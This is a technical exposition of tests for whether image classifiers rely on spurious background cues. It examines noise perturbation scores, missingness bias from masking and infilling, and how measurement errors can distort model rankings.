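The total noise also increases with the size of the region. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, each with three colour values. If the object fills a fifth of the frame, it contains about 30,100 of these values and the background about 120,400. With σ = 0.25 everywhere and no clipping, the total noise, measured as in the drake example, is about 0.25 × √30,100 = 43 on the object and 0.25 × √120,400 = 87 on the background.

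If an object fills a share p of the image, the background gets √((1 − p)/p) times as much total noise as the object. This ratio is 2 when the object fills a fifth of the image, 1 when it fills half, and 0.5 when it fills four-fifths. A model can therefore look more dependent on the background when a bird is small in a wide landscape, and less dependent on it when the same bird is shown close up.

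To equalise the totals in the example, the tester would have to double σ on the object to 0.5, which would make the bird much harder to see than the water. Equal σ keeps the two regions about equally legible but leaves the totals unequal. Each choice leaves an imbalance, so a finding is more convincing if it holds under both.

Singla and Feizi made the same correction as for the drake in 15 of the 34 classes that had met their 20-point criterion. The table shows seven of them.

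| Class | Drop from noise on spurious feature (points) | Drop from noise on core feature, same σ | Drop from noise on core feature, matched total |
|---|---|---|---|
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Bulbul (a bird) | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Brambling | 33.8 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 36.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
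| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Matching the noise reverses which drop is larger for the house finch, coucal and jacamar, and for the bulbul the two drops differ by a single image out of 65. The spurious feature still has the larger effect in the other 11 classes, including the drake. Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar, which is mostly right for the direction of the effect. But only seven of the 15 classes still show a gap of 20 points, so the count of 34 classes depends heavily on how much noise the testers applied.

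Moayeri and colleagues also repeated their study with matched totals, at eight levels from 25 to 200, and found nearly identical trends across models. This is compatible with the reversals above because unequal areas directly distort a comparison between two regions, whereas a comparison between two models uses the same pictures and noise for both.

### Noise on hand-masked objects

The RIVAL10 study is the best test of noise that avoids misplaced heatmaps, because it uses hand-drawn masks. Moayeri and colleagues compared 17 models, all of which labelled at least 91.8% of clean pictures correctly, so differences in basic ability were small.

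Adversarially robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), far below standard ResNets. SimCLR, a ResNet-50 trained without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, had the next lowest. CLIP's training on captions also seemed to lower RFS, in both ResNets and transformers. Among transformers trained with labels, the DeiT models scored much lower than the ViT models, which have nearly the same design but a different training recipe.

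Sensitivity also depended on the class. Models were often more sensitive to noise around a ship than to noise on the ship itself, although ViTs had high foreground sensitivity for every class.

Adversarial training lowered the score in both noise studies, but the results differ on how much the size of the changes used in training matters. Moayeri and colleagues found that it made little difference for robust ResNets. In Singla and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 trained against small changes had a relative core sensitivity (RCS) of 0.48, about the same as the standard network's 0.46, while one trained against larger changes had an RCS of 0.31.

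Transformers' RFS rose as the noise grew stronger, while ResNets' RFS stayed mostly flat. At low noise strengths, some transformers scored below ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers shift their attention away from a region as it becomes more corrupted. If so, the noise changes what the test is meant to measure, since a transformer may use the background of a clean picture and ignore it in a noisy one.

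Singla and colleagues found that transformers rely more on spurious features than convolutional networks do, but they tested at only one noise strength, σ = 0.25. This is just above the second weakest of the seven strengths in the RIVAL10 study (60/255, or about 0.24), at the weak end of the range, where transformers look worst. Stronger noise might have changed their result, though not necessarily, because their masks and final layers differed from those in the RIVAL10 study.

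A score can also depend on σ even when the classifier's attention doesn't shift. Suppose classifiers L and M both need to detect the duck's head and the water. L stops detecting water at σ = 0.2 and the head at σ = 0.3, and M does the reverse. At σ = 0.25, noise outside the core makes L fail on every picture and noise on the head has no effect, so its RCS is −1. M's RCS is +1. Both classifiers need the two cues equally, and their scores differ only because L's water detector and M's head detector fail at a lower noise level.

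Classes also differ in how much noise lowers a model's accuracy on them. Singla and Feizi report that a model labelled every clean picture of triumphal arches and ostriches correctly. With very strong noise (σ = 2) on the spurious regions, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches. When only one noise strength is tested, it is hard to tell whether a model relies on the cue or just can't recognise noisy images.

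### When noise raises accuracy

Noise outside the core region made four of the 42 models tested by Singla and colleagues more accurate.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.18% | 91.16% | +3.98 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 88.07% | 91.19% | +3.12 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.69% | 85.12% | +0.43 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.09% | 93.36% | +0.27 |

The test set has more than 200,000 pictures, so chance can't explain gains of three or four points. Gains also occur in single classes when the noise falls on the object. Singla and Feizi found that noise on a core feature of the class raised accuracy by 12.3 points for "titi", a monkey, at σ = 0.4, and by 9.2 points for "projectile" at σ = 0.25. These are net gains of eight and six images out of 65.

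Noise may have hidden background objects that had led the model to a wrong label. In that case the model was using the background, and doing so caused errors. The noise may also have made the object easier to locate by leaving it as a clean patch in a grainy image, or it may have lowered a competing class's score more than the correct class's.

Another possibility is that the clean pictures didn't suit these models. EfficientNet-B4 did worse on them than the smaller EfficientNet-B0 (89.52%), ResNeXt-50 did worse than ResNet-50, and ResNet-34 did slightly worse than ResNet-18. The pictures come from ImageNet's training set, and models trained on heavily altered copies tend to fit the originals less closely. Such models may also cope better with noise. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the answer may differ between models.

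Whatever the cause, the gain improves the score. EfficientNet-B4 has an RCS of 0.33, but it would have been 0.16 if the noise had left the model's accuracy at 87.18%. About half of the score therefore comes from an effect that the argument for the test doesn't explain.

Singla and colleagues also use this model to show that clean accuracy is not enough to judge a classifier. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differ by 0.37 points in clean accuracy and by 9.23 points in core accuracy, of which 3.98 come from the gain under noise.

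Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. If noise corrects 5% of a model's answers and makes another 5% wrong, core accuracy equals clean accuracy, and the model appears unaffected. Counting the answers that change in each direction would avoid this.

### Models that have trained on altered pictures

Most modern classifiers train with augmentation, or random changes to the training images such as crops, colour shifts or erased patches. DeiTs use much heavier augmentation than ViTs to make up for less training data. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this made DeiTs more sensitive to backgrounds, and Singla and colleagues offer a similar conjecture, since many augmentations damage the object itself. But ViTs, unlike DeiTs, also trained on ImageNet-21k, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation.

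Augmentation may also simply teach a model to tolerate degraded images. Singla and colleagues found that noise outside the core lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for a base-size DeiT and 5.2 points for the matching ViT. On the assumption that a model is unaffected by noise in regions it does not use, the DeiT seems to use the background less. But its RCS is lower, at 0.22 against 0.27, because noise on the core also hurt it much less.

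Core Risk Minimization (CoRM) takes this further by training on almost the same noise that the test uses. Singla and colleagues proposed it as a way to make models rely on core features. It minimises the average of

ℓ(f(x + z ⊙ (1 − c)), y)

where f is the model, x the picture, y its label, c the core mask, z random noise and ℓ the usual classification loss. The model has to name the object while the rest of the picture is noisy. If the mask covers the whole picture, this becomes ordinary training.

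In practice, they drew one noise pattern per picture. They found that networks "overfit to noise in the non-core regions" and did worse on clean pictures, so they left the noise out of randomly chosen batches. They also tried a gradient penalty to make the loss less sensitive to small changes in non-core pixels. The table gives averages over four training runs of a ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
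|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.633 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

Noise training raised core accuracy by 7.21 points, though the runs varied by 6.36 points. The combination raised it by 11.84 points. Either the models relied less on the background, or they learned to ignore this kind of noise when it surrounds a clean object.

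Spurious accuracy gives some evidence against the simplest form of the second explanation. A model that had learned to tolerate noise anywhere should also do better with noise on the object, but these models did slightly worse. However, they never trained with noise on the object, so they may instead have learned to discount grainy regions, in which case they could still use a clean background as much as before. The overfitting that Singla and colleagues noticed fits this possibility.

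Noise training and gradient penalties need not remove a classifier's reliance on the water, as J and K show. K gets 4 points from the water, but noise barely changes its total, so noise training does little to change K. The gradient penalty depends on the squared weights and, other things equal, is 1,600 times as large for J, even though J doesn't use smooth water at all.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for linear regression. Suppose D background pixels each reveal the label exactly, and one object feature reveals it with an error variance of 1/10. Training with noise of variance 1 on the background gives the object feature 10/(10 + D) of the total weight, which is half when D is 10 and 1% when D is 990. Although the noise makes each pixel unreliable, the model can recover the cue by averaging over the pixels.

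They also trained networks with Singla and colleagues' noise method and tested them without random noise. In Decoy-MNIST, half of each picture shows a handwritten digit and the other half shows a decoy that reveals the correct label in training but matches a wrong label in testing. Plant contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, and its test pictures have a uniform background. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the harmless ones include a coloured patch. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst.

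| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Random noise on irrelevant regions | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes to irrelevant regions | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Training with random noise helped on Plant, perhaps because the background cues there were fragile, as Heo and colleagues suggest. It helped only a little on Decoy-MNIST and not at all on ISIC. So whether noise training reduces reliance on a cue depends on the cue, and a better score under the same noise doesn't show whether reliance fell.

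After training against worst-case changes, a model on ISIC had learned to withstand changes to the patch's pixels but still seemed to rely partly on the patch. It correctly labelled 99.0% of the harmless lesions with a patch. When Heo and colleagues replaced the patch with its average colour, accuracy fell to 62.2%, with a spread of 17 points between runs.

For CoRM, similar tests would be more informative than another noise test. If CoRM reduced reliance on the spurious cue, its models should lose less accuracy than ordinary ones on natural photographs with little of the cue, and they should give fewer false labels to photographs of the cue alone. A control model could be trained with equally strong noise on randomly placed regions. If its core accuracy rose by as much, the gain would not be due to the core masks.

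## What blanking out or replacing a region changes

Noise at σ = 0.25 leaves the water around a duck visible, so a classifier can depend entirely on the water and still lose almost no accuracy. A tester can instead remove the water to see whether the classifier needs it, but every pixel must have a value, so the tester has to replace the water with something. Premise 3, that the edit weakens the cue and does nothing else, holds only if the classifier responds to the replacement as if nothing were there.

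### Why a hole needs a filling

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A 3-by-3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine weights and adds up the results, so it can't skip a value. At the edge of a hole, some of the nine values come from the duck and the rest from whatever fills the hole. Zeros don't solve this, because a zero is a colour too. (Most ImageNet models first subtract the dataset's average colour, so for them zero is a medium grey.)

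*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) finds no clear justification for any of the usual fills. Black is popular because inputs near zero seem neutral in a simple model that only sums weighted inputs. Real networks also add constants, and a partly black picture has edges that the original lacked. A single random colour is just as arbitrary, and a random colour for every pixel produces grain, as added noise does.

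Blurring has the opposite fault of leaving part of the cue in place. A blurred pond, for example, is still blue. Jain and colleagues blurred entire ImageNet pictures and could still roughly tell what many of them showed. A classifier that keeps its answer after blurring may therefore still be using the cue.

### Crossword puzzles, mazes and cartons

Jain and colleagues call the errors that a fill causes "missingness bias". To measure it, they divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of the squares. They painted the removed squares black for a ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for a ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

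With a random half of each picture blacked out, the ResNet-50 often predicted one of a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". The scattered black squares resemble a crossword. The ResNet-50 labelled a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. The ViT-S mostly labelled it "flatworm", and once "sea slug".

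The ResNet-50's predictions bore little relation to its original ones once a quarter of the picture was black. They also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Some of those squares may have held useful evidence, because the researchers ranked relevance with a saliency map, which is a rough guide. But losing evidence wouldn't explain why the model classifies pictures of unrelated things as crosswords.

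Filling with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture, or a random colour per pixel also gave much the same results. Blurring and very large squares each reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The pattern also appeared in a ResNet-18, an Inception-v3, a VGG-16 and an adversarially robust ResNet-50.

Jain and colleagues then examined LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by repeatedly removing random sets of squares. It fits a linear model that uses the presence or absence of each square to predict the class score, and takes each square's weight as its importance. They ran LIME with eight fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the top-ranked squares under two different colours matched hardly more often than randomly chosen squares would.

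A common way to check an explanation is to remove the squares it ranks highest and count how many predictions change. The researchers did this for the ResNet-50 with four rankings: its own, one from a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, one from the ViT-S, and a random one. All four changed its predictions at about the same rate. This doesn't prove that LIME's ranking was uninformative, because the check also blacks out squares. If almost any set of black squares changes the prediction, even a perfect ranking will do no better than a random one. For the ViT-S, the researchers dropped squares instead of blacking them out. Its own ranking changed the most predictions, and the random one changed few.

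The same bias may have affected Plumb and colleagues' test with tennis rackets, which covered the people with grey boxes. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 COCO pictures and compared each model's list of other objects before and after. The ResNet-50's list changed more than the ViT-S's. The ResNet-50 may depend more on people, but the black fill probably accounts for some of the difference.

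### What a silhouette gives away

A fill can also raise accuracy. If a tester blacks out a pair of sunglasses along their outline, the black region still has the shape of sunglasses. A classifier that still answers "sunglasses" may be using that shape, but it will seem to have recognised them from the face alone.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether a mask's shape gives away the object it hides. They covered the object with a mask that followed its outline, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask has the same area and colour, but it no longer shows the object's outline and usually leaves part of the object visible, so accuracy should rise a good deal. With black or grey fills, accuracy rose much less than expected for sunglasses and obelisks, and it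 could fall for some classes, such as T-shirts. The outline apparently helped the model about as much as seeing part of the object.

The colour of the fill matters too. Obelisks are often grey and sunglasses black, so a region filled with that colour still looks like the object. This makes the classifier seem to rely on the surroundings more than it does. In other classes, the fill hides reliance on the surroundings by making the classifier choose the wrong class. For example, a ResNet-50 often mistook a blacked-out prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a blacked-out bee eater for a kite or a vulture.

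*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a dataset that lets researchers compare several kinds of removal on the same pictures. It groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures per class. A program traced the object's outline for the variants that needed one, and the researchers discarded bad tracings from the test set. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on unedited pictures of the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11.1%.

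| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| No-FG | black along its outline | unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-B | under a black box | unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | under copies of a strip of background | unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same class | 89.9% |
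| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in the list | 71.2% |

Accuracy is 21.8 points higher on No-FG, which keeps the object's silhouette, than on Only-BG-B, which covers the object with a black box. The silhouette may not explain the whole gap, because the box also hides some background around the object. Only-BG-B and Only-BG-T hide the same pixels, so the 9.6-point difference in accuracy between them must come from the fill.

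A box that covers an object still reveals its size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, so it could not learn about backgrounds. It still labelled 23.6% of the Only-BG-B pictures and 22.6% of the Only-BG-T pictures correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

### Subtracting the damage done by editing

Mixed-Rand keeps the object and replaces its background with one that says nothing about the class. It would be natural to compare accuracy on these pictures with accuracy on the originals, but the cut-out objects have rough edges and traces of their old backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same. Both contain cut-out objects on new backgrounds, so the damage from cutting and pasting should largely cancel. What remains is the effect of a background that fits the class. The control makes a large difference for two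 ResNet-50s:

| Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet pictures of the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 20.7 | 14.3 |

With the control, the second network depends on backgrounds more than twice as much as the first, although the two seem to depend on them about equally without it.

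The cancellation is only approximate. A rough edge may make an object harder to recognise and so make the classifier rely more on the background than it would in an ordinary photograph. The difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand would then overstate its normal reliance on the background.

Xiao and colleagues don't apply the control everywhere. They report that a ResNet-50 trained on a smaller set of unedited pictures requires the background for about 35% of images, meaning that it labelled the full picture correctly and the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly. The network scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy fell 32.4 points on Mixed-Rand, but it also fell 12.2 points on Mixed-Same, where the new background came from the right class, so editing damage probably accounts for a good part of the 35%.

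### Fifteen classes without a core mask

Salient ImageNet has no core masks for 15 classes, including ski, snorkel, sunglasses and howler monkey, because crowd workers labelled all five units for each class as spurious. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had people draw the missing masks on 19,097 training and 750 validation pictures. Workers first had to pass an exam by drawing outlines whose intersection over union with reference outlines was at least 0.65. Five workers outlined each validation picture, and a majority vote decided whether each pixel belonged to the mask.

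The researchers then removed the objects in three ways. They painted the object's exact shape grey, painted its whole box grey, or filled the box with neighbouring background, as in Only-BG-T. They tested a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT, which both kept their ImageNet features and got a new final layer for the 15 classes. The models still classified 67% to 84% of the pictures correctly by the missing object's class ("ordinary" rows in the table below), compared with 6.7% for guessing.

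Missingness bias is unlikely to explain accuracies this high, since it usually pushes predictions towards unrelated classes. Silhouettes can't explain them either, because accuracy stayed above 67% even with boxes hiding the outlines. The test is easier for a network with only 15 labels, which can't output "crossword puzzle", but the original DeiT, with all 1,000 labels available, also predicted the missing object more than half the time. For these classes, the surroundings are often enough to predict the label.

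Accuracy fell much less when objects were removed from Hard ImageNet than when Moayeri and colleagues removed them from RIVAL10. This is weaker evidence about the background because the Hard ImageNet objects are smaller, so the fills cover less of the picture.

They also used Hard ImageNet to compare two ways of training the final layer: CoRM, with both the noise and the gradient penalty, and deep feature reweighting, which trains on equal numbers of pictures with strong and weak spurious cues. If training works, accuracy without the object should fall and relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) should rise.

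| Model | Training of the final layer | Intact pictures | Object grey | Box grey | Box filled with background | RFS at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% | −0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | CoRM | 92.9% | 76.2% | 69.1% | 68.3% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | reweighting | 94.4% | 73.5% | 67.5% | 66.7% | −0.27 |
| DeiT (small) | ordinary | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% | −0.19 |
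| DeiT (small) | CoRM | 96.4% | 81.0% | 78.7% | 80.8% | 0.02 |
| DeiT (small) | reweighting | 96.7% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 77.9% | −0.20 |

CoRM improved the ResNet-50's noise score but barely changed how often the network predicted a missing object. Reweighting made the noise score worse and the removal results slightly better. With 750 pictures, one percentage point is seven or eight pictures, so the small differences may be due to chance. Still, CoRM's gain under noise didn't carry over to removal, which fits the suspicion that it improves robustness to noise more than it reduces reliance on the background. New final layers can only reweight existing features, so CoRM might achieve more if the whole network were trained with it.

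### Retraining on pictures with holes

One remedy is to include missing regions in the training pictures, so that they are not new to the model at test time. In 2018, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which trains new copies of a model on pictures with missing pixels and then runs the removal test on the copies. Jain and colleagues tried a version that removed a random half of the squares from each training picture. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its answers through the removal of many more squares, and LIME's rankings now beat random ones on the removal test.

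Training the ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, but the more serious objection to retraining is that it produces a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Training on images where the water is often missing encourages the network to learn the bill and the feathers as well. If the retrained network then recognizes the bird without the water, this doesn't show that the original could.

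Many published models have already been trained on partly blanked images, though not in preparation for a removal test, because augmentation often covers random patches with grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi blanked out random squares of images and averaged accuracy over every amount of removal, from none of the image to all of it. With grey squares, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 24.0% and one trained with heavy augmentation averaged 72.3%.

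### Carrying the mask through the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi leave the network's weights alone and change how each layer handles the hole. Their method, layer masking, passes a mask through the network along with the picture. At each layer it does the following:

1. It sets the hidden values to zero.
2. It fills the rim of the hole with the average of the nearest visible values, then fills the next ring from those, until the padding is as wide as the layer's filter.
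3. It applies the layer as usual.
4. It updates the mask, counting an output as visible if any of its inputs was visible.

When the network averages its final grid, the method includes only the visible cells, so if 10 of 49 are hidden, the result is the average of the other 39. No information from the hidden pixels gets through, and the padding prevents a sharp edge. Most of the improvement over grey fills came from the padding. Averaged over several ways of dividing the picture and removing parts of it, accuracy was 44.0% with grey fills, 45.0% with layer masking that padded with zeros, and 56.0% with the full method.

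High accuracy after removal isn't enough to recommend a method, because a blur too light to hide the cue would also score well. Comparing accuracy across removal orders is more informative. The table gives the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy, again averaged over every amount of removal, with relevance taken from Salient ImageNet's masks.

| Squares removed | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
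| At random | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| Most relevant first | 34.0% | 37.4% | 48.4% |
| Least relevant first | 58.2% | 62.1% | 70.3% |

Replacing random squares with black or grey reduced accuracy more than replacing the most relevant squares first. The opposite should happen if accuracy falls because evidence disappears. Relevant squares tend to lie together, whereas random ones are scattered across the image. Under layer masking, removing the relevant squares reduced accuracy the most, as expected.

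Layer masking also revealed less about the object's shape than black or grey fills did. Average accuracy with layer masking was lower than with those fills when Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the object along its outline, and higher when they broke up the mask.

Layer masking loses its advantage on networks already trained on images with grey patches. On the heavily augmented ResNet-50, it averaged 60.5% for random squares, compared with 72.3% for grey. Such a network may still recognise sunglasses from the outline of the grey patch covering them, so the best method can differ between classes. Balasubramanian and Feizi recommend choosing the method for each model and picture.

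### Leaving a patch out

A vision transformer makes removal easier. It turns each image patch into a token (a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position), and its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can drop the tokens for the water without replacing them. Jain and colleagues found that their ViT-S also handled blacked-out squares better than the ResNet-50, but dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Training the ViT-S with half the tokens missing changed its behaviour little, which suggests that missing tokens were not especially unusual inputs for the original model.

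Dropping tokens is less precise than painting over pixels, because the tester has to keep or drop a whole token even if it covers both duck and water. The remaining tokens keep their positions, which still show the shape of the removed region, although the network has had little reason to learn to interpret such gaps.

Kang and colleagues removed patches in this way in their test for spurious cues. They measured a patch's influence as the drop in the model's confidence in the correct class when that patch was removed. One score divides the largest influence outside the object's box by the largest inside it, and another uses the averages instead. A score above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. They compared three versions of the same transformer on 26,317 pictures that all three labelled correctly, leaving out pictures whose boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 patches.

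| Training of the transformer | Ratio of largest influences | Ratio of average influences |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| DINO (no labels, learns from its own outputs) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| MAE (no labels, learns to fill in missing patches) | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Since the architecture is the same, Kang and colleagues attribute the differences to training and conclude that DINO emphasizes the object more. With the test, they also found watermarks that had influenced predictions.

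This test suits watermarks because a watermark may fit into a few patches. Water around a duck can cover a hundred patches, so removing one leaves the other 99, and a network that depends entirely on the water could still get a low score. The results also vary with the size of the box around the object. For the transformer trained with labels, the ratio of largest influences fell from 0.88 for objects of up to 40 patches to 0.51 for objects of 121 to 160, while the ratio of averages rose from 0.37 to 0.64. The fall is partly arithmetic, since a smaller box leaves more patches outside it, any of which could have the largest influence. Some boxes are also wrong or inconsistent. For example, one box for "rapeseed" surrounds a few plants and another surrounds the entire field.

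Convolutional networks have no tokens to drop, so a study comparing them with transformers has to either remove regions differently for each architecture or give up the advantage of dropping tokens.

### Painting over the gap

Inpainting fills the hole with likely content from a generative model, so the picture looks natural and has no black squares. But the model may put back what the tester removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if a tester cuts out a dog's snout, the model may paint another. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting because a model might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would make the flower seem sufficient for the label "insect". Removing a background could fail in the same way, since a model given a duck without its background may well paint water.

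*Corner Cases* introduces the dataset Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, which also starts with inpainting. One network finds the object's outline within its annotated box, the researchers widen the outline to avoid leftover edges, and a second network fills in the area inside it. They then shrink the contents of the original box and paste them onto either the same inpainted background or one from another picture. As with Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, both versions contain a pasted object. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 when the object is in the centre of a picture 224 pixels wide. The model labels 80.2% of ordinary validation pictures correctly.

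| Width of pasted box | Own background | Random background | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 72.4% | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| 84 pixels | 62.2% | 23.4% | 38.8 |
| 56 pixels | 45.8% | 11.8% | 34.0 |

The background matters much more when the object is small. However, the differences may overstate reliance on spurious cues. If a picture shows two ducks and only one has a box, the other duck stays in the background. It then indicates the right answer in the "own background" version, and a wrong one when that background is randomly placed behind a different kind of object. The researchers acknowledge this problem but think it is rare, because the boxes mostly agreed with those of a separate object detector.

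The pasted boxes also include a little of the object's original surroundings. When the researchers pasted only the outlined object at the largest size, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 55.2% on its own background and from 55.9% to 31.3% on a random one. They attribute the drop to poor outlines, especially for thin objects such as insects, but losing the surroundings inside the box may also have contributed.

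### Correcting the answer instead of the picture

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave both the picture and the network as they are and adjust the class scores. Their example is a transformer that finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" once black squares cover other parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after removal:

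bias = Σ q(c) · log(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of intact pictures that the model assigns to class c, q(c) is the share after removal, and the sum runs over all classes. If the model's answers go from 50% "tumour" and 50% "healthy" to 10% "tumour" and 90% "healthy", the bias is 0.37. If removal changes as many answers from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour", the bias is 0, so the measure misses errors that balance out.

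Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, replaces the list of class scores z with Wz + b. It chooses W and b so that the answer after removal matches the model's answer on the intact picture as often as possible. This takes little computation and has a single best solution that training reliably finds. On medical images, text and tables, they found that MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. They also tested a transformer that ignores the removed patches, following Jain and colleagues. On one of the three image datasets, this lowered the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150, while MCal lowered it to 0.009. Ignoring patches may therefore work less well outside ImageNet.

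MCal could mislead tests for spurious cues because it is fitted to restore the classifier's original answer. Suppose a classifier recognises dog sleds by the snow and answers "husky" when the snow is removed. MCal could learn to raise the score for "dog sled" whenever "husky" scores highly after removal, and the classifier would then appear not to rely on snow. The risk is smaller if testers fit the correction on images with randomly chosen patches removed, since some snow usually remains visible. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that a correction of that size can overfit.

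## How these errors can reorder models

A score can be wrong for every model and still rank the models correctly. If noise lowers every classifier's accuracy by the same five points, regardless of which cues it uses, all of them look more dependent on the noisy region than they are, but the most dependent one still ranks last. Premise 4 is that the errors are equal across models, or that the score corrects for any differences.

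### When an error leaves the order alone

Suppose a model's score is its true reliance on the background, r, plus an error, b. Model 1 relies on the background more than model 2. The scores rank the two correctly if

b₂ − b₁ < r₁ − r₂

If the errors are equal, they cancel. Unequal errors do no harm as long as they differ by less than the models do.

There is no reason to expect most errors in mask and noise tests to be equal across models. Mask fit, the spread of background noise and a model's reaction to grey patches all vary with architecture, training data or augmentation, which are the factors researchers want to compare.

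An equal loss of accuracy can reorder models when accuracies are combined into a ratio. In Singla and colleagues' table, Swin-S, a transformer, has a relative core sensitivity (RCS) of 0.22, and a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 has 0.14. Suppose noise outside the core had lowered both models' accuracy by another three points for reasons unrelated to any cue. Swin-S's RCS would fall to 0.04 and CLIP's to 0.10, reversing their order. Swin-S would lose most of its score because the gap between its core and spurious accuracy is only 3.9 points, compared with 10.4 for CLIP.

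### The ranking of 42 models

Across the 42 models, the mean RCS was 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks. The two zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest scores. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Singla and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on spurious features because they lack the assumptions about images built into convolutional networks, though they stress that this needs further experiments.

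Some of their results don't fit a simple ranking by architecture. Transformers and ResNets trained without labels, using MoCo-v3 or DINO, scored about the same. Training without labels was associated with a lower RCS in ResNets (by 0.15 on average) and a higher RCS in transformers (by 0.10).

The 0.38 average covers four robust ResNets. The two trained against small changes to the input averaged 0.45, slightly above their standard counterparts, and the two trained against larger changes averaged 0.31, so the whole decline comes from the second pair.

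### Clean mistakes in the denominator

For 39 of the 42 models, average accuracy under noise (ā) is above one half, and the RCS formula then reduces to three simpler quantities. Let e be the share of clean pictures that the model gets wrong, d_in the accuracy it loses to noise inside the core region, and d_out the accuracy it loses to noise outside it. Then

core accuracy = 1 − e − d_out

spurious accuracy = 1 − e − d_in

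The gap between them is d_in − d_out. The denominator is 2(1 − ā), which equals 2e + d_in + d_out. So

RCS = (d_in − d_out) / (2e + d_in + d_out)

Mistakes that a model makes without any noise cancel out of the numerator but count twice in the denominator, so they lower the score even though they aren't evidence about which region the model uses.

This penalty is largest for models that tolerate noise well. Take two hypothetical classifiers, N and P, which both mislabel 8% of clean pictures and lose three times as much accuracy to noise inside the core as to noise outside it. N loses 30 points to noise inside the core and 10 to noise outside it, so its RCS is 20 / (16 + 40) = 0.36. P loses 3 points and 1 point, so its RCS is 2 / (16 + 4) = 0.10. Singla and colleagues introduced the division to keep general noise tolerance from affecting the score, but N and P get different scores even though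 they differ only in noise tolerance.

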